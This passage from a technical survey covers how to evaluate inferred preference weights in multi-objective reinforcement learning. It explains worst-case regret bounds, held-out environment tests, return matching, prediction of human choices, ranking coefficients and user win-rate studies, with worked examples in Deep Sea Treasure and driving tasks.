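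The averages are low partly because the five features are independent of each other in the random groups. If the features often conflicted in a real population, more choices would be close calls and the average could be higher. The study also tests single choices rather than policies that act over many steps, so it has no optimiser error.

### Worst-case regret from the weights alone

Flanigan and Si calculate worst-case regret exactly, without searching through groups of candidates. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the difference between the features of the best candidate and those of the candidate chosen with the inferred weights. Worst-case regret is the solution to

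$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}\in[-1,1]^k}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}\le 0$$

A linear programme maximises the person's loss, subject to the condition that the chosen candidate is at least as good as the best one under the inferred weights. Otherwise, the algorithm would not have chosen it. Standard software solves this programme quickly.

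The same calculation works for return vectors if each objective's return lies between 0 and 1 and any combination of returns could occur in some environment. The table shows the results for the four pairs when their weights are applied to returns in that range.

| | True and inferred treasure weight | Normalised regret in Convex Deep Sea Treasure | Worst-case regret over all such environments |
|---|---|---|---|
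| Pair 1 | 0.75 and 0.51 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Pair 2 | 0.11 and 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Pair 3 | 0.05 and 0.06 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Pair 4 | 1.00 and 0.42 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

The worst environment for Pair 1 offers a choice between returns of (0, 0.96) and (1, 0). Under the inferred weights, both have a utility of 0.49, so the agent may pick either. Under the true weights, their utilities are 0.72 and 0.25, so picking the second loses 0.47. For Pair 4, the worst-case regret is the maximum possible.

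A small weight error guarantees low regret in all these environments. Flanigan and Si prove that if the absolute differences between the true and inferred weights add up to $\varepsilon$, regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. The inner-product limit derived earlier gives a tighter bound of $\varepsilon$, which is 0.48 for Pair 1 and 0.02 for Pair 2. Weight error can therefore be used to bound regret in unknown environments with limited returns, although it is a poor predictor of regret in any particular one.

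### Low error on the data and high regret

Another way to score an inference is to compare the rewards that the true and inferred weights give on a set of recorded steps. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error of this kind in a learned reward function guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward function with that error still leads to a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because a policy trained on the learned reward visits different situations from those in the data. The paper also shows that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy.

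The danger is smaller when the objectives are known. A neural network can fit nearly all the recorded steps and still be badly wrong about a rare situation. A weighted sum of known rewards has only a few numbers to get wrong, and the same error in the weights applies everywhere. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the reward vector for a recorded step, the average squared error in the reward is

$$E=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{r}\big)^2\Big]\ \ge\ \lambda\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

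Here $\lambda$ is the smallest average of $(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r})^2$ over the data for any unit vector $\mathbf{v}$. If $\lambda$ is well above zero, a low reward error means the weights are nearly right, which limits the regret in any environment where returns are bounded.

If $\lambda$ is zero, the mismatch that Fluri and colleagues describe can occur here too. Suppose the agent never hits a car or bumps into a wall in any of the Traffic recordings, so the rewards for collisions and wall bumps are zero at every step. For a Fast and Safe demonstrator, moving the whole collision weight of 0.47 onto wall bumps would not change the reward at any recorded step, so the error would be zero. But an agent trained on those weights would not be penalized for hitting cars.

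More recordings of the same kind would not fix this. Villin and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They divide the regret in a new environment into a part that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and a part that comes from combinations of weights that none of the training environments reveal. More demonstrations from those environments do not reduce the second part.

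### Averaging and maximising regret over held-out environments

The most direct remedy is to calculate regret in several environments not used for inference. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend using several test tasks, as is common elsewhere in machine learning. The evaluator keeps the true and inferred weights fixed, finds the best policy for each set of weights in every test environment, and reports the average and maximum regret.

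For the driving robot, inference A has an average regret of 0.125 over the two goals and a maximum of 0.17. Inference B has an average of 0.26 and a maximum of 0.52. Inference A is better on both measures, although it has higher regret on the second goal. Two environments are too few to rely on, but the example shows how to use average and maximum regret to compare two inferences when each does better on a different task.

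*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns the maximum into a pass mark. A learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every one of them. For preference weights, the condition is

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \text{Reg}_e(\mathbf{w},\hat{\mathbf{w}})\le\varepsilon$$

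where $\text{Reg}_e$ is the regret in environment $e$. The paper considers exact transfer, with $\varepsilon$ at zero, unrealistic when the demonstrations are limited.

Environments with large returns can dominate both scores, so it is usually better to normalise the regret. One method is to calculate the share of the possible return lost in each environment and average the shares, which treats every environment as an equally important test of the weights. Flanigan and Si instead divide the total loss by the total that was at stake, which gives little weight to choices that hardly matter to the person. If a demonstrator loses 1 unit out of a possible 2 in one environment and nothing out of a possible 98 in another, the first method gives 25% and the second gives 1%. The evaluator should say which one they used.

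Noise in the estimates also tends to inflate the maximum regret. If an inference has no regret in any of 100 environments, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the largest estimate will be about 1.25 on average. Rerunning both policies in the worst few environments with new random seeds shows whether the regret there is real. Adding environments can raise the maximum but can't lower it, so two maxima are comparable only if they come from the same set of environments.

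### Choosing the test environments

The evaluator should choose the set of test environments before scoring any inferences. For any two weight vectors that point in different directions, someone can build an environment that separates them, as the two-treasure examples show, so every imperfect inference fails if there are no limits on the environments.

If the evaluator knows where people will use the weights, the test environments should resemble those settings in roughly the right proportions. Ellis and colleagues similarly build information about the intended setting into their measure of how well a learned reward matches the true one. When the test environments match the expected settings, the average regret estimates what a typical user would lose. For the maximum regret, including rare and extreme conditions is more useful than matching those proportions.

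*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) takes most of its test environments from the ends of each parameter's range, such as very low friction, to get varied behaviour. Its benchmark mostly varies the starting state and the rules of the environment, and avoids purely visual changes because they leave the Pareto front essentially the same. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, an evaluator could therefore change the distances to the treasures rather than the colour of the water. In Traffic, the evaluator could change the number of cars or the width of the road.

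The rewards must keep the same meaning and units throughout, or part of the regret will come from the change of units.

Some environments are too easy to show which inference method is better. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's driving examples, nearly all the random weight vectors were close to the best for four of the five users in two of the tasks. A simple check is to score a constant guess, such as equal weights, in every environment. Where the guess has almost no regret, a good inference can't do noticeably better. Such environments still belong in the average if users will often encounter them.

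Test environments that are too similar to the training environment can hide differences between methods. Villin and colleagues compared ways of choosing where to observe an expert, using sets of ten randomly generated environments. All the methods did about equally well when the ten environments gave the same information about the reward, but those that learned from only one environment did worse than the others when the environments differed widely.

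Villin and colleagues then tested the rewards in 1,000 unseen environments, after 100 demonstrations from a varied training set. The largest regret was about 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and 0.20 when the learner cycled through all ten. It fell to 0.13 when the learner always picked the environment expected to reveal most about the reward. (Their regret includes a bonus that the expert receives for acting randomly.)

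The most informative environments can be unexpected ones. In a maze experiment, the learner often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The expert moved at random in these, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach. An evaluator can similarly search for test environments where the true and inferred weights lead to the largest regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest that such a search, unlike a random sample, could give a limit on the regret in any test task. The limit would hold only for the kinds of environment that the search covers, and only if the search finds the worst one.

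It is safest to find new policies in each environment. Reusing one weight-conditioned agent everywhere would take much less computation, but current agents generalise poorly. Teoh and colleagues trained agents on many variations of six domains and compared the trade-offs they achieved with the best known ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best algorithm scored 0.66 in a simulated moon landing and only 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. In a room with lava, one such agent wandered near the goals at all three weight settings plotted. An agent like that could get almost the same returns for the true and inferred weights, so the regret would look small because the agent was bad at the task.

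Poor generalisation can also produce negative regret. Teoh and colleagues trained an agent on many versions of a hopping robot, then looked for the weights that gave it the highest return under one fixed reward. On normal ground the best weights favoured speed, while on slippery ground they balanced speed against keeping the body upright. A perfect optimiser would always do best with the true weights.

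Finding new policies takes a lot of computation. With 20 test environments, one demonstrator and three inference methods, the evaluator needs 80 policies, before repeating any training run with a different random seed. If that is too many, the evaluator can use small environments where exact planning is possible, or first screen the inferences with the worst-case calculation above, which needs no policies.

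## Scoring when the true weights are unknown too

Return error and regret both require an agent trained on the true weights, which nobody can train for a real person because that person's weights are unknown. An evaluator can still use the person's recorded behaviour and, if the person is willing, their answers to questions. These allow weaker tests, which can fail in different ways.

### Comparing returns with the demonstrator's own

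The evaluator runs an agent on the inferred weights from the same starting situations as the demonstrator. The agent's return vector $\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}$ takes its usual place in the comparison, and the demonstrator's average return $\mathbf{V}^{E}$ replaces that of the missing agent. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every objective, then for any preference weights

$$\big|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{E}\big|\;\le\;\sum_n w_n\,\big|V_n^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}-V_n^{E}\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_n w_n=\varepsilon$$

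The last step works because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the result holds for the true weights even though nobody knows them. If the submarine's time and treasure returns are both within 2 of the demonstrator's, the demonstrator would assign the two trips values that differ by at most 2.

Abbeel and Ng made this argument in 2004 using the straight-line distance between the returns instead of the largest gap. They did not require the demonstrator to be optimal, and they allowed for a demonstrator who cares about something missing from the list of objectives. The agent may then do worse than the demonstrator, by at most an amount proportional to the largest reward the list omits in any situation.

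The comparison is only as good as the estimate of $\mathbf{V}^{E}$. For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$ if it has

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $k$ is the number of features. With five objectives, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, that is about 5,300 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and a consistent person needs far fewer. If the number of steps varies between trips with a standard deviation of 5, then 25 recordings give an average with a standard error of 1 step.

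Averages can also hide what the person does. Someone who fetches the treasure worth 34 on half their trips and the one worth 124 on the other half has an average return of (−11, 79). An agent that always fetches the treasure worth 78 in seven moves comes within 4 of that average on both objectives, although the person never fetches that treasure. The evaluator should also look at the returns of individual trips.

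Clumsy demonstrators are a more serious problem when the true weights are unknown, because the evaluator can't compare agents with the best policy for those weights instead. Suppose a demonstrator with a treasure weight of 0.4 wants the treasure worth 122 but wastes four moves reaching it, for a return of (−21, 122). The table compares four agents with this demonstrator. An agent's shortfall is the largest amount by which it does worse than the demonstrator on any one objective.

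| What the agent does | Return | Squared distance from the demonstrator | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches 122 and wastes four moves | (−21, 122) | 0 | 0 |
| Goes straight to 124 | (−19, 124) | 8 | 0 |
| Goes straight to 122 | (−17, 122) | 16 | 0 |
| Goes straight to 116 | (−14, 116) | 85 | 6 |

The agent that copies the demonstrator's mistakes scores best by squared distance. The agent that goes to the treasure worth 124 gets an error of 8 even though it beats the demonstrator on both objectives, and the agent that does exactly what the demonstrator wanted gets 16. Allowing a tolerance, as in the $\delta$-equivalence described earlier, doesn't help when a wrong outcome is closer than the right one.

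Counting only shortfalls avoids penalizing an agent for doing better than the demonstrator. If no shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$, the agent's utility is at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's for any weights, by the same derivation with the gains left out. But the test is too lenient to show which weights are right, since the agents that go to 122 and to 124 both pass. The worse the demonstrator performs, the more agents pass.

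### Predicting choices the method has not seen

A person who can't steer a submarine well may still know which of two trips they prefer. The evaluator shows them $N$ pairs of trips and checks whether the inferred weights predict the answers. If $\mathbf{V}^{A_i}$ is the return of the trip they chose in pair $i$ and $\mathbf{V}^{B_i}$ is the return of the one they rejected, the prediction accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen trip has the higher utility under the inferred weights:

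$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^{A_i}-\mathbf{V}^{B_i})>0\big]$$

The log-likelihood also takes account of how confident each prediction was. It needs a model of how people choose, and a common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a trip rises smoothly with its advantage in utility:

$$\text{LL}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot(\mathbf{V}^{A_i}-\mathbf{V}^{B_i})\big)}$$

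$\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better trip. *Promptable Behaviors* sets $\beta$ to 1 when it uses this model to infer weights from comparisons. Because preference weights must sum to one, $\beta$ also depends on the units of the rewards. An evaluator should therefore fit $\beta$, using only the answers already given to the inference method.

A coin toss scores $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, on every question, a useful baseline. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and someone chooses the treasure worth 124 over the one worth 122. An inferred treasure weight of 0.42 gives that choice a probability of 0.42 and scores −0.87, slightly worse than a coin toss. If the person chooses 124 over 112, an inferred weight of 0.19 gives the choice a probability of 0.07 and scores −2.65.

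Both measures depend heavily on the questions. In one example, the demonstrator has a treasure weight of 0.75 and prefers the larger treasure in every pair, while the inferred weight is 0.19.

| Pairs in the test | Number of pairs | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Among the six nearest treasures | 15 | 15 |
| Among the four furthest treasures | 6 | 0 |
| Among all ten treasures | 45 | 34 |

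The same inference has an accuracy of 100%, 0% or 76%, depending on which pairs it is tested on. The six pairs it gets wrong in the second row matter most in practice, because they include the treasure that the demonstrator wants. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that predictive measures suit user studies because they don't need the true weights, but describe them as indirect and dependent on the validation set.

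People also contradict themselves, which limits how accurately any weights can predict their answers. The evaluator can estimate this limit by asking some questions twice. If a person gives the same answer 85% of the time, and their slips are independent and equally likely on every question, they give their real preference about 92% of the time, so no inferred weights can be expected to predict their answers more often than that.

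### When good predictions and good behaviour come apart

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, compared log-likelihood with cosine alignment and relative reward (the ratio behind relative regret), both of which need the true weights. Their robot learns preference weights by showing a user two trajectories at a time. The user moves a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory. The alternative to the slider was a "soft choice" between the first, the second and "about equal".

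In a driving simulation with ten objectives, they tried three ways of picking the questions. One picks whichever question should tell the robot most about the weights (information gain). Another compares trajectories that are each best for some plausible user but bad for the other (maximum regret), and the last picks at random. These are the averages over 284 simulated runs after 20 slider questions:

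| How the robot picks questions | Alignment | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.77 | 0.99 |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different alignments of 0.86, 0.76 and 0.75.) Maximum regret led to essentially perfect behaviour despite its poor alignment. Yet in a further set of runs it had the lowest log-likelihood of the three methods, below even random questions. Wilde and colleagues explain that it concentrates on trajectories that could be the best, so it reveals little about mediocre ones, which were common in the randomly generated validation questions.

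Noise in the answers affects log-likelihood too. When Wilde and colleagues tripled the noise, all three ways of picking questions had nearly the same log-likelihood. A model built for noisy answers spreads its probability over the whole slider, so a bad prediction lowers the log-likelihood only slightly. Log-likelihoods are therefore comparable only between methods tested on the same answers with the same assumptions about noise.

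Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies with people, who taught a robot arm how to serve them a drink. After ten questions with each method, participants saw the trajectory that was best under the learned weights and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten more random slider questions for validation. The first study had 18 participants:

| Feedback and questions | Log-likelihood | Rating |
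|---|---|---|
| Slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| Slider, random | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| Soft choice, random | −51.2 | 3.9 |

With random questions, the slider predicted answers far better than soft choice, but participants rated its trajectories slightly lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second study, with 14 participants and information-gain questions, the slider again had a much better log-likelihood (−28.8 versus −46.0), and the ratings again did not differ significantly (4.5 versus 4.2).

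The validation questions also used a slider, which could have favored the slider on log-likelihood. To check this, Wilde and colleagues replaced half of a smaller validation set with soft-choice questions, and the slider still did better. They suggest that the task was so easy that ten questions of either type were enough to find a good trajectory, but that predicting how someone compares two poor trajectories takes more knowledge of their weights.

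The slider had 21 positions, so guessing at random, with equal probability for each position, would score −30.4 over ten questions in natural logarithms, or −43.9 in base 2. The soft-choice models scored worse than that in both studies, whichever base Wilde and colleagues used, yet they still produced trajectories that people liked. The poor predictions probably come from the model of how people use sliders, which Wilde and colleagues say may be inaccurate.

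### Asking people to rank behaviour

Instead of pairs, the evaluator can have someone rank a set of recordings and compare their ranking with the one that the inferred weights produce. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score the agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard correlation between two rankings that may contain ties:

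$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number that appear in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other.

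Suppose someone watches four submarine trips, each by the shortest route, and ranks the treasures 116, 124, 78, 34 from best to worst. With an inferred treasure weight of 0.19, the utilities are 10.70, 8.17, 9.15 and 4.03, so 78 ranks above 124. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the person had called 124 and 78 equally good, $P$ would be 5, $Q$ 0 and $Y_0$ 1, and the coefficient would be $5/\sqrt{5\times 6}$, or 0.91.

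Any treasure weight between about 0.21 and 0.38 reproduces this person's ranking perfectly. With some of those weights the submarine goes to the treasure worth 116, and with others it goes to the one worth 122, which the person never saw. The recordings therefore need to include the behaviours the evaluator wants to tell apart. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of recordings, and they took theirs from partly trained agents of low, medium and high skill.

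Ranking 12 recordings takes effort, but it may be enough to estimate the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 54 reward functions in a small grid world where an agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They repeated the calculation with different numbers of recordings. Coefficients from 12 recordings had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200. The average rose to 0.93 for coefficients from 25 recordings and 0.98 for those from 100.

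They also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 recordings and then chose between two reward functions, several times. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficients and 93% of the time with them. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale when they saw the coefficients.

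This is good evidence that the coefficient is easier to use than a list of reward values, but weaker evidence that it can judge inferred weights. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, not from a person, so it contained no human inconsistency. Most of the choices were also between reward functions of very different quality, and two good inferences would be much harder to separate. In 11 of the 12 pairs listed in the paper, agents trained on the worse reward function went without hunger for fewer than two steps per episode on average, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one.

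*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used 400 comparisons in a racing game to test how well the coefficient predicted which trained agents would be preferred later. The coefficient became reliable only with many comparisons, and the paper's main experiments had collected at most 40.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also introduces Soft-TAC, a version of the coefficient that can serve as a loss function for learning rewards from human preferences. A method trained this way should do well on the rankings it learned from, so it has to be tested on new ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares learned rewards with known ones using the trajectories encountered during training, so the comparison doesn't show how well the learned rewards would rank unfamiliar behaviour.

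### Showing people what the agent does

*Promptable Behaviors* tested its inferred weights on people more directly. A household robot searches for an object while balancing five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. The researchers wrote five scenarios, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child, and inferred weights for each from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions. Participants then read a scenario and saw two trajectories, one generated with the weights for that scenario and the other with the weights for a different one. The win rate is how often they preferred the matching trajectory, so choosing at random would give 50%.

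The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights that human experts had designed for the scenarios.

| Source of the inferred weights | Similarity to the experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 | 58.8% |
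| Written instructions, read by ChatGPT | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Groups of two rank first on both measures, but the order of the rest differs. The weights from written instructions are further from the experts' weights than those from a demonstration, yet they have a higher win rate. The weights from a demonstration are twice as similar to the experts' weights as those from single comparisons, but their win rate is barely higher. The experts' weights are themselves guesses about what someone in the scenario would want, so the similarity column measures agreement between two guesses.

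With 200 judgements per method, the win rates would also have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to obscure most of the differences in the table. A low win rate can have causes other than bad weights. For example, one scenario has a user who is late for a meeting and another has a robot with little battery left. Both call for a quick search, so even perfect weights might produce two trajectories that nobody could match to the right scenario. Testing the experts' weights the same way would show how high a win rate the agent and the scenarios allow.

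### Which test to use

The choice depends on what the demonstrator can provide and what the weights are for:

- If there are only recordings, and the demonstrator is competent, compare returns. If the demonstrator is clumsy, report the shortfalls instead and treat a pass as weak evidence.
- If the weights will predict what a person chooses, test them on held-out choices of the kind they will have to predict. Report accuracy and log-likelihood per question next to the score for guessing.
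- If an agent will act on the person's behalf, show the person its behaviour among several alternatives, without saying which is which, and ask for a ranking.

All of these tests need demonstrations or answers that weren't used in the inference. This matters most for the projection method and MWAL, which already match returns as they search. Holding out demonstrations at random isn't always enough, because those from the same starting point may all be identical. Holding out whole situations, such as different starting points or a different map, is better. If an evaluator uses the held-out data to choose or adjust a method, that method needs a final test on fresh data.
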